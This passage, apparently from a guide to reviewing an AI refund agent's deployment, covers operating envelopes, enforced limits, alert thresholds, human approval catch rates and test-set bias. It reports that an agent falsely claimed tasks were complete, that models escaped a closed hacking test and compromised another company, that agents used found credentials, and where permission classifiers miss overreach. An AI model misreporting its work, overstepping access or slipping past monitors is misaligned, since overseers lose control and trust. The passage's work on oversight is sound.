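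The agent also has to interpret the clause, and it may do so differently from both people. Dhuri (2026), an independent researcher, found a case of this by accident in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*. Dhuri gave four coding agents small programming tasks and a one-page file of rules, then scored their work with tests the agents could not see. One rule required a key on any request that might arrive twice, such as a payment, so that the program could recognise a repeat. Another required the agents to implement exactly what each task asked, and the tasks did not mention keys.

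Three of the agents followed the task, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. The fourth, Codex CLI, followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported that the task was complete although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests.

Dhuri had not planned the clash and accepts that Codex CLI's reading was defensible. The hidden tests followed Dhuri's own reading, and each agent did each task only once under each condition, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other rules. Still, four agents read the same sentence in two ways. If the retailer changes its model, the agent may apply a clause differently even though the wording is the same. The reviewer should have the agent sort the 50 requests as well, and repeat the exercise whenever the model changes.

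### What happens at the edge

A clear limit is of little use if the agent improvises when it reaches one. Suppose the operating envelope covers only orders of $300 or less, and a customer asks for a refund on a $310 coffee machine. To be helpful, the agent might offer a partial refund of $300. That would satisfy a rule against refunds of more than $300, but the order would still be outside the envelope. The agent should pay nothing and pass the case to a person.

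When a clause contains a number, the reviewer can test both sides of it, with orders of $300 and $301 and deliveries 30 and 31 days ago. Tuan and Sanyal generate such pairs for every regulation with a numerical threshold. Clauses without numbers need examples instead, such as a message that is half in Spanish or one that adds a second order in its last line.

The reviewer should also ask how many requests fall outside the envelope. If 12% do, people will have to handle 1,200 cases a month. At $4 per human check, that comes to $4,800, and settling a whole case will usually cost more than checking a proposal. The retailer should know this figure before it approves the envelope. Otherwise, a manager who sees the bill later may tell the team to let more cases through.

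### Written and enforced boundaries

The reviewer should ask what enforces each clause of the operating envelope. "The agent refunds only orders of $300 or less" could mean that the payment system rejects refunds on larger orders, or only that the agent has been instructed not to issue them, and the wording doesn't show which.

Burugupalli and colleagues similarly distinguish nominal autonomy, which is what the agent does in the intended workflow, from effective autonomy, which is what it could plausibly reach through its tools, credentials and network connections if a control failed. They base the risk rating on effective autonomy, using a ten-level scale.

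If the retailer had said that its agent only recommends refunds and that staff pay them, the agent would be at level 5. But if the agent's credentials also allow it to pay refunds, its effective level is 7, which covers carrying out approved actions within a set scope. The framework multiplies the level by factors for how hard the actions are to reverse, how hard they are to trace, and how serious the consequences are. With factors of 1.25, 1.25 and 1, level 5 scores 7.8 (moderate risk) and level 7 scores 10.9 (high risk).

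These scores are not reliable enough to base much on, though the advice to rate what an agent can reach is sounder. The paper describes the factors as illustrative, and when it tests a lower set, three of its four example uses drop a category. The refund agent's score would also drop, from 10.9 to 8.5. The levels are only ranks, and nothing shows that level 8 is twice as risky as level 4, so multiplying them has no firm basis.

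Dhuri's experiment aimed to measure what a written boundary achieves by itself. Three of the four agents worked on tasks that each included one of four temptations, such as a destructive shortcut or a planted instruction. They worked with the rules file, with no file, or with a neutral file of about the same length. At three of the four boundaries, Dhuri could place a gate in front of the service the agents were using. The gate was a simple filter, without AI, that blocked and logged forbidden requests. Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts, so the experiment did not measure what those would have stopped.

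With the gate in place, agents sent forbidden requests in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. The gate blocked all of these requests. All five runs used the same agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. With the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service refused some of them.

Dhuri says these results can't settle whether the rules file changes what agents do at a boundary. At those three boundaries, a mistake in the script put the gate in front of every run with the rules file and every run with no file, so the experiment didn't test the file without a gate. Dhuri's advance plan also required at least 20 runs per group for a verdict, and there were only 15, so none of the four hypotheses about boundaries received one. Even zero crossings in 15 runs would be consistent with a true rate of about one in five. There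 was one hint of an effect. In all five of its runs without the rules file at one boundary, OpenCode used an access token it had found. With the file, no such token reached the service, although the gate blocked one attempt to use one.

The paper's title is therefore more definite than its evidence about boundaries. Dhuri cites more direct evidence from a study of ContextCov, a tool that turns written rules into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the tool and 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. The general argument for hard limits, which hold regardless of how the model behaves, is even stronger.

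Dhuri points out that a gate can stop only what someone has listed in advance. At the retailer, a gate could enforce the price limit but could not reliably recognise a promise of compensation in an email. For clauses like the one on compensation, the reviewer should record that the retailer is relying on the agent's compliance, and ask how anyone would notice a breach.

### When the real envelope differs from the stated one

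Even an enforced boundary may not be where the organisation thinks it is. Burugupalli and colleagues discuss a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped an internal test of their hacking ability, reached the open internet and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. The test was supposed to be closed, but the models' actual operating envelope included whatever they could reach from it.

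Burugupalli and colleagues conclude that isolation is a control that can fail and that organisations should demonstrate it works. They count test environments, network routes and credentials as part of the system under review. They would also treat a test with weakened safeguards as a separate context of use, because evidence about the normal deployment doesn't cover it.

Dhuri's study contains a small and harmless example of the same problem. On three successive days, Dhuri wrote in the working log that the faulty script matched the registered plan. Dhuri found the error more than two weeks after the experiment, while reading the gate's logs. The set-up also let every agent read the access keys for four companies' services. One agent printed all four, although no agent used a key belonging to another agent's supplier. Dhuri made these mistakes despite publishing the plan in advance and checking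 the work with unusual care, so an ordinary company could easily make similar ones.

At the retailer, this would most likely be a test copy of the refund agent that still has live access to the payment or email system. The configuration documents show what the retailer intended. To find the real envelope, the reviewer has to attempt actions from the agent's own account under controlled conditions, such as refunding a $301 order or viewing another customer's purchases. She should do this on both the test copy and the live one, because a limit may exist on only one of them. For example, the gate that Tuan and Sanyal propose for blocking uncertified agents would operate in live systems but not in development or staging, where teams try out new versions.

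### Changes that end the approval

An approval covers the deployment the reviewer examined, so the envelope should list the changes that would void the approval. Tuan and Sanyal tie their certificate to specific versions of the agent's code, the model, and the formal description of the business from which they derive the envelope. A change to any of these voids the certificate, which also expires after a set time and doesn't transfer to another agent.

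This rule is easy to apply, but if the retailer stores the agent's instructions with its code, even correcting a spelling mistake would end the approval and require a new validation. Burugupalli and colleagues ask for a new validation only after "material changes" to things such as models, prompts, data sources, tools, permissions or intended use. That is more practical, but someone has to decide what is material, and two people may disagree about that just as they did about "routine".

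The retailer can decide in advance how most changes would affect the approval. A new model, tool, data source or group of customers, or a higher refund limit, would suspend the approval until the reviewer had repeated the relevant tests. After a change to the instructions' wording, the team would rerun the 50 requests and the edge cases, and the approval would stand if the results were the same.

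A new group of customers is the easiest change to miss, because the code and the model don't need to change. If the retailer opened the service to business customers who order 40 kettles at a time, Tuan and Sanyal's certificate could remain valid even though much of the evidence behind it would no longer apply.

A clause about new models works only if the retailer knows which model it is using. Dhuri planned to test Codex CLI with gpt-5.6-sol, but the command did not specify a model, and the tool used gpt-6.1-sol. Another agent, Gemini CLI, recorded two different models within single steps. OpenCode's records did not show which model its supplier had provided. A retailer that buys its agent as a service may know even less, so its contract should require notice of model changes and its logs should record the model behind each request.

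### Agents with no fixed job

The refund agent has one job, but a general assistant with access to email, a browser and company files may do tasks as different as booking travel and reconciling invoices. Its owner may have bought it to avoid listing tasks in advance. Its operating envelope could be so broad that it excludes almost nothing, or so narrow that the agent can't do what it was bought for.

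One reply is to approve the agent for one task at a time. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, has built a rating system on this principle. As McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, describe it, an agent climbs the ladder separately for each task:

| Level | What the agent has shown for that task |
|---|---|
| R0, research grade | It may be able to do the task |
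| R1, capable | It can do the task in usual circumstances |
| R2, bounded | It stays within its intended task |
| R3, confidential, controlled and robust | It protects confidential data, leaves the user in control, and copes with unusual circumstances |
| R4, secure | It resists attackers and people who try to misuse it |
| R5, reliable | It behaves consistently and predictably, and can explain its actions |

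"Bounded" comes early because the later claims depend on it. If people can also use a refund agent to draft contracts, a reviewer can infer little about how it will handle the contracts from evidence that it protects confidential data when handling refunds. In one of the paper's invented examples, a car-sales agent is capable, bounded and controlled but may reveal the lowest price the dealer would accept. A dealer who knows this can still decide whether to trial it.

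The ladder was mostly a plan when MLCommons published it in December 2025, and no task had moved beyond R0. One of its first tasks was retail order management, with evidence from a public test in which agents cancel, return and exchange orders under a store's rules. McGregor and colleagues reported how often agents succeeded in four runs in a row, and judged that performance was not yet good enough to justify a test for R1. Models have improved since, so these results are weak evidence about what agents can do now.

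Approval by task can also miss risks, because tasks that are harmless separately can be harmful together, like the refund agent's order and email tools. The reviewer therefore also has to examine combinations of tasks, and their number grows quickly as the organisation adds tasks.

The other reply is to start with a narrow envelope and widen it in stages. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study of how to test military systems, recommended this for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. It compared the method to training medical residents. The system learns all its skills, but at first it may use only the least risky one, under supervision. As it works, it records what it would have done with riskier capabilities. Testers use those records to decide when to give it more to do and when to reduce supervision.

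The retailer could begin with orders up to $50 and have a person approve every refund. For orders between $50 and $300, staff would make the decisions, and the agent would only log its recommendations. The retailer would need many of these recommendations before widening the envelope. If 1% were harmful, 300 of them would include about three harmful ones. But if the true rate were 2%, there would still be about a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer, so the retailer could not reliably tell from 300 cases whether more expensive orders carry twice the risk.

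Logged recommendations also don't reveal some risks, because customers never see them. While staff still decide each case, a fraudster can't discover that the agent would accept a false claim for $250. The first weeks after each widening of the envelope therefore need closer supervision, even if the logged recommendations were good.

Neither reply gives the owner of a general assistant everything they wanted, because under both the agent starts with a short list of tasks and the owner needs evidence to extend it. An owner who refuses any list is asking the reviewer to approve everything the agent can technically do, so the reviewer should treat all of that as the operating envelope and ask for evidence that covers it.

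## Whether the alert thresholds are justified

One clause of the refund agent's operating envelope depends on an alert threshold that the envelope does not specify. The retailer has left this threshold at the supplier's setting of 0.8, so a supplier that knows nothing about the retailer's losses or staff has in effect decided which refunds a person sees. Regulators offer little help with choosing a better number, but the reviewer can work one out from a few facts about the deployment.

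### Why a threshold needs a base rate

Most alerts can be false even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose the retailer tests the monitor at a threshold of 0.5 and finds a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The agent proposes 10,000 actions each month, and 100 of them are harmful. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful actions and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The checkers therefore receive 585 alerts, and only 90 of those (15%) are real.

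If the base rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, the same monitor would flag nine of the ten harmful actions and about 500 harmless ones, so under 2% of alerts would be real. Checking every alert would cost about $2,030, slightly more than the $2,000 the retailer would lose from all ten harmful actions if it checked nothing.

A supplier can measure error rates in its own laboratory, but the base rate depends on the retailer's customers and refund policy. The base rate is hard to measure because nobody investigates the refunds that score below the threshold. For $4,000, the retailer could have people check 1,000 random actions. If they found ten harmful ones, the true base rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8% (at 95% confidence), and the share of alerts that are real could be anywhere from 8% to 25%. Evidence such as empty return parcels costs less, but it arrives weeks later and doesn't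 reveal every fraud.

### From costs to a threshold

Whether a check is worth making depends on four quantities. Let p be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, L the loss if it goes through, r the cost of a human check, and h the share of harmful actions that the person catches. The retailer pays r for every check. The check prevents a loss only if the action is harmful and the person notices, so on average it saves p × h × L. It is worth making when p × h × L is greater than r, or:

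p > r ÷ (h × L)

With r = $4, L = $200 and h = 0.8, the threshold is 4 ÷ 160, or 2.5%. The retailer should have a person review any refund that has more than a 2.5% chance of being harmful.

If losses vary, the retailer can apply the same rule to the expected loss and check a refund when p × L exceeds r ÷ h, or $5. A refund that could lose $50 would need a 10% chance of harm to justify a check, and one that could lose $300 would need about 1.7%. The rule ignores harmless refunds that checkers wrongly refuse. If they refused 10% of those, and each refusal cost $20 in goodwill, the threshold would rise from 2.5% to about 3.7%.

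A monitor's score is not a probability, and a score of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of harm. To convert one into the other, the retailer can sort past actions by score and count how many in each band turned out to be harmful. The results might look like this:

| Score | Actions a month | Harmful | Share harmful | Cost of checking them | Loss prevented if h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and above | 150 | 60 | 40% | $600 | $9,600 |
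| 0.5 to 0.8 | 435 | 30 | 6.9% | $1,740 | $4,800 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 200 | 6 | 3.0% | $800 | $960 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 1,215 | 3 | 0.2% | $4,860 | $480 |
| Below 0.1 | 8,000 | 1 | 0.01% | $32,000 | $160 |

The threshold should be 0.3, because the share of harmful actions stays above 2.5% down to that score. At the supplier's setting of 0.8, 40 harmful actions a month go through without anyone seeing them. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would add $2,540 a month in checking costs and prevent $5,760 in losses. Most of the net gain comes from lowering it to 0.5, and going from there to 0.3 adds only $160 a month, so a reviewer has strong grounds to object to 0.8 but little reason to object to 0.5.

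With the threshold at 0.3, only 0.2% of actions in the next band down are harmful, and checking them would cost ten times what it saved. The average for all alerts can be misleading because about 12% of them would be real, which might suggest that there is room to check many more actions.

### The permission classifier in Claude Code

Companies rarely publish the error rates behind their thresholds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) is an exception. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. In auto mode, a language model acting as a classifier makes most of those decisions instead, allowing or blocking the proposed actions.

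Many actions never reach the classifier, because Claude Code automatically allows edits within the user's own project and tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to the classifier. Its first stage quickly decides whether to allow or flag an action, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons through the same evidence before deciding. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

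Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work. It measured misses on real cases where the agent went beyond what the user authorised, and on 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms in ordinary work | Misses, real overreach | Misses, simulated data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

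The second stage thus removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the base rate of harmful actions, which the article does not give. If it is 0.1%, then among 10,000 actions the second stage would avoid about 809 false alarms and miss about one more of the ten harmful actions (10.4% of ten). That is about 780 avoided false alarms for each extra miss. At a base rate of 1%, it would be about 77.

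By choosing both stages, Anthropic has therefore implicitly judged that one extra miss is less bad than several hundred false alarms, if harmful actions are about that rare. If each false alarm required a $4 human check, 780 of them would cost about $3,100. Saving that much would easily justify missing an action that causes a $200 loss, but not one that destroys a company's main database.

A false alarm in auto mode usually costs much less than $4, because the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer method. A person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Even so, the first stage alone would be hard to work with, because at its false alarm rate of 8.5%, a session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

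Changing the alert threshold would not fix many of the misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

Anthropic calls the 17% figure "the honest number", though it rests on only 52 cases. The company says whether it is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auto mode is a large improvement for users who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully approved every action themselves.

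### Whether people catch what reaches them

The size of that careful group and the 80% catch rate that the retailer assumed for its checkers are both empirical questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if they approved it.

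The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, or about 5%. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. In this study, adding a weak human check to a good classifier made almost no difference.

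Anthropic ran the study and published it in support of a change to its own product. The testers knew they were in an evaluation and had none of their own projects at risk. A developer responsible for a live customer database might read prompts more carefully. The article gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this study, even though a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It also doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt, so the fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between testers with long sessions and those with short ones.

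Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 99.9% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. An approval rate reveals little about attention unless someone knows how many prompts deserved a refusal. Better evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read and object to some requests, although they may reject a plan for reasons other than danger.

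If the retailer's staff caught only 13.6% of harmful refunds, the cost rule would give 4 ÷ (0.136 × 200), or about 15%. Only refunds that score above 0.8 would then be worth checking, so the supplier's setting would happen to be right. After paying for the staff, the checks would reduce the retailer's $20,000 monthly losses by only about $1,000.

With such poor checkers, the retailer might do better to refuse some refunds automatically. Suppose refusing an honest customer costs $30. If people catch 80% of harmful refunds, having them check a refund is the cheapest option when its probability of harm is between 2.5% and about 37%. If they catch only 13.6%, checking is never the cheapest option, and the retailer should pay refunds whose probability of harm is below about 13% and refuse the rest.

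### What independent studies found

Other researchers have found higher catch rates, though for different tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of this overreach. However, overreach is not always harmful. The action they approved most often was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which some people would welcome.

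What the checker sees also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied actions that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, but the request doesn't show that the file contains the raw invoices. The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen, and each volunteer made 12 decisions.

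With a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the screen also showed the user's original instruction, the relevant history and the combined effect, they approved 24.2%. With a plain log of the same facts in time order, they approved 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having the information at all, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. People also approved fewer of the harmless requests with the fuller screen (85.8% instead of 91.7%). Half of all the requests were malicious, which may well have made people more alert than they would be if only one in a thousand were.

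The retailer's double refund has the same structure. "Refund $45 for order 1183" looks correct unless the checker can also see that the agent refunded the same order last Tuesday. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the fuller screen added about 17 seconds to the median decision. If six minutes of a checker's time costs $4, those 17 seconds cost about 19 cents, which is little to pay for a large rise in the catch rate.

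In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people with at least basic programming skills on agent-written code. Some of it contained defects that the automatic checks did not reveal. The participants found and fixed 28 of 71. In 34 of the 43 failures, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A checker's confidence is therefore poor evidence for the value of h.

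The table below applies the cost rule to each catch rate, using the retailer's figures of $4 and $200. The studies measured different things, so the last column shows only how much the threshold depends on h.

| Study | What people had to catch | Share caught | Threshold for the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command among ordinary prompts | 13.6% | 14.7% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in code | 39% | 5.1% |
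| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Requests that broke the user's instructions | 45% | 4.4% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Actions beyond the user's request | 59.6% | 3.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest screen | Requests that broke the user's instructions | 75.8% | 2.6% |

People did even worse when someone had tampered with the agent. In a study of 303 participants, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% noticed the tampering. None of these studies observed professional staff doing their usual work over several months, which is the retailer's situation, so the retailer will have to measure how well its own checkers do.

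### How many alerts people can handle

Approval fatigue means that people pay less attention to each request as the requests pile up. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found evidence of it outside the laboratory, in 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval, which the paper attributes to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. A retailer that lowers its monitor's sensitivity because staff "always approve these" could be mistaking fatigue for preference.

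*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of reviews. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. Turan applied the simulation to 125 coding actions that rules and a language model had scored for risk.

Beyond a certain point, sending more actions to the human reviewer let more dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50 reviews, the best policy sent the reviewer 72% of the 125 actions, and 22% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer received all 125, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. With a capacity of ten reviews, 56% got through under the best policy and 69% when the reviewer received every action.

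That result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, as Turan acknowledges. No human reviewer took part, so the numbers shouldn't guide staffing. But an independent reviewer can use the model to show how lowering the threshold could lead to fewer harmful actions being caught. Suppose one person at the retailer handles every alert, works 21 days a month and has a capacity of 25 alerts a day. At a threshold of 0.5, there are about 28 alerts a day, and Turan's formula implies that the person would catch nearly all of the 90 harmful actions flagged each month. At a threshold of 0.1, there would be about 95 alerts a day, and the person would catch only about 57 of the 99 harmful actions flagged each month.

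There is some evidence that fewer prompts do not by themselves make people more careful. In Yan's study, a model handled the routine actions for one group, who saw ten prompts instead of 18. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the group who saw every prompt. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

Attention may also lapse when the queue is short. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. These numbers are small, from 12 and six people respectively, but they suggest that a single good result may be enough to make a checker less careful.

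Turan also asked how far reviewers agree on what is risky. Three reviewers played by AI, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, labelled the same 125 actions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.52, which Turan describes as moderate. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Human staff might agree more or less. If they disagree as much, a miss rate partly depends on whose labels the retailer used.

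Turan limits this argument to cases where no later event shows who was right. Where the truth comes out later, as it often does in banking fraud, Turan would measure both people and software against it. Many refund claims are similar, since an empty parcel or a second claim for the same kettle shows who was right. The retailer should measure its error rates against such outcomes where it can, and use staff opinions only for the rest.

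### When human approval is worth its cost

Under the cost rule, many checks on small refunds are not worthwhile, but checks are well worth making when a mistake would be very expensive. Suppose an agent could delete a customer database, causing a $100,000 loss. Even if people caught only 13.6% of harmful deletions, a $4 check would be worthwhile if the probability of harm exceeded 0.03%. With a base rate of 0.1%, a person should check every proposed deletion. Deletions would be rare, so the checker could spend half an hour on each. If that check cost $20 and caught 80% of harmful deletions, the threshold would still be only 0.025%.

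Despite its results, Anthropic similarly recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it said in March that auto mode could not simply replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Yan also cites an outside stress test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some cases of overreach when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

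According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a useful approval step requires that the agent be able to pause before a consequential action, give a person structured information, and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. In one of its examples, Amazon's Bedrock Agents, the person can either confirm the action or take control to change its details or supply missing context. For the refund agent, taking control would let a checker correct an order number instead of rejecting the whole refund.

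Asking earlier may help too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four forms of supervision with 48 participants. Strategies built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions, but people were not much better at stopping such actions once they appeared. This fits Anthropic's finding that users reject plans much more often than individual commands. A single refund takes too few steps to need a plan, but an agent that issued refunds in bulk after a product recall could submit one.

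Human approval can also establish who was responsible for a decision, a benefit the cost rule leaves out. A retailer may reasonably want a named person to be accountable for every large payment. But a name on the approval record is not evidence that the person examined the payment.

### What a justification must contain

A reviewer who doesn't know the reasoning behind a threshold can't tell whether the organisation chose it deliberately or inherited it. More organisations are now in the retailer's position. By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A company that has never chosen a mode is relying on Anthropic's balance between misses and false alarms.

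For the refund agent, a written justification should contain:

1. The cost of a check, the loss from a harmful action and the cost of wrongly refusing a customer, with the source of each estimate.
2. The base rate, the period it covers and how the retailer measured it.
3. The miss rate and false alarm rate at the chosen threshold, with intervals.
4. The share of harmful actions that the checkers catch.
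5. The most alerts each checker can handle in a day, and what happens above that number.
6. A named owner who can change the threshold.
7. A date for resetting it, and the events that would bring that date forward.

Retailers will often have no figure for the fourth item. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting known bad cases into the approval stream and counting how many of them people catch. The retailer could plant 50 fake refund proposals over a month, with a safeguard to stop any from paying out. If staff caught 40, the estimate of h would be 80%, with a range of about 66% to 90%. The cost rule would then give a threshold between 2.2% and 3.0%. That is precise enough, and the checks would cost $200.

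The exercise can also serve as training. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first round, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51% in the second round, although practice may explain some of the increase.

For capacity, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. It also suggests tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers look at each one, and how often they overrule the agent. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. At six minutes each, 585 alerts take about 59 hours a month. If the retailer has assigned one person for 30 hours, that person has about three minutes for each alert, whatever the justification assumes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers,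 similarly says that managers should count supervision as work and leave time for it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking how acceptance rates change as people tire. The retailer could compare approval rates in the first and last hours of a shift, since the mix of refunds should be roughly the same. The paper also recommends moving people between tasks and choosing overseers who do not benefit from approval, which would rule out a checker whose bonus depends on how quickly customers get their money.

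The threshold should be reset on a scheduled date because its inputs change. If the retailer tightened its returns policy and the base rate halved, the share of harmful actions among refunds scoring 0.3 to 0.5 would fall from 3% to about 1.5%. Checking them would cost $800 a month and prevent about $480 in losses, so the threshold should rise to 0.5. A new fraud scheme could make a lower threshold necessary within days. The owner therefore needs the authority to change the threshold between reviews, and should record each change for the next reviewer.

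Error rates need confidence intervals because the same percentage can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Ten misses in 100 harmful test cases give a miss rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 18%. Two misses in 20 cases give the same rate, but the interval is about 1% to 32%.

The retailer should also say which cases the rates come from. In March, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real overreach and 5.7% of simulated data leaks. By August, Anthropic had strengthened the classifier, and it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had designed to defeat it. Anthropic warns against treating that 7% as the miss rate in real use. If a supplier quotes a single miss rate for the retailer's monitor, the figure is incomplete without the kind of behaviour it was measured on.

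## Whether the test set represents real use

The miss rate that the retailer's supplier quotes for the monitor depends on the cases used to test it, and so do the agent's own test results. Before the retailer uses either figure to predict next month's losses, the reviewer has to find out where the cases came from and how closely they resemble what customers send.

A representative test set is for estimating how often the agent fails, so its mix of cases has to match real use. A stress set is for finding out how the agent fails, so it contains hard cases, such as a forged receipt or a customer who changes her story partway through. If the agent fails 40 of 100 stress cases, the retailer has found faults to fix but has no reason to expect 40% of real refunds to go wrong. If the agent passes 1,000 typical requests, the retailer knows roughly what to expect in an ordinary month, but it may still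 not know how the agent handles forged receipts, which might arrive once in 5,000 requests.

Many test sets mix typical and hard cases, because teams add a case whenever something goes wrong. This makes the overall pass rate hard to interpret. The reviewer should ask the team to label each case as typical or hard and report a separate pass rate for each group.

### Correcting the mix

Suppose the refund agent proposes a harmful action on 0.2% of routine requests and on 3% of disputed ones, where the customer's account conflicts with the retailer's records. Disputed cases take longer to write, so the team's test set is 90% routine and 10% disputed. In real traffic, 30% of requests are disputed. The reviewer can correct for this by weighting each type's failure rate by its share of real use:

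expected failure rate = sum over all types of (real share × failure rate)

| Mix | Calculation | Failure rate | Harmful actions a month | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, 90/10 | 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 3% | 0.48% | 48 | $9,600 |
| Real traffic, 70/30 | 0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 3% | 1.04% | 104 | $20,800 |

The uncorrected test result would lead the retailer to expect less than half the harm it will get, even though every test case was realistic and the team scored them all correctly.

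The correction requires only the real shares, not new tests. If a staff member sorts 300 random requests and finds that 90 are disputed, the real share is probably between 25% and 35%, and the expected failure rate is between about 0.9% and 1.2%. The sorting takes a day or two.

If the team reweights its results, the test set doesn't have to match the real mix of requests. Failures are more common among disputed requests, so the estimate for that type needs more cases. With 1,000 cases split 90/10 between routine and disputed requests, the standard error of the reweighted estimate (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) is about 0.52 percentage points. With about 380 routine cases and 620 disputed ones, it falls to 0.26. Achieving the same reduction with the 90/10 split would take four times as many cases.

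Reweighting has two weaknesses. A type with no test cases has no failure rate to weight, so the formula leaves it out without warning. The types may also be too broad. If the team's disputed test cases are all about delivery dates, but real customers mostly dispute whether an item was already broken, the 3% was measured on the wrong kind of dispute. The reviewer should compare a few dozen real and test cases of each type.

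### What a clean result proves

A test with no failures is weaker evidence than it looks. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is where np = 3:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 clean cases, the true failure rate could still be 1%. At the retailer, that means 100 harmful actions a month, about as many as it has now, so the result would be consistent with no improvement. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 clean cases.

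The rule assumes that the cases are independent and randomly sampled from real use. The 500 polite, single-order messages that the retailer's team wrote meet neither condition. Ten rewordings of one complaint about a kettle are closer to one case than to ten, because an agent that handles the first correctly will probably handle the rest correctly too.

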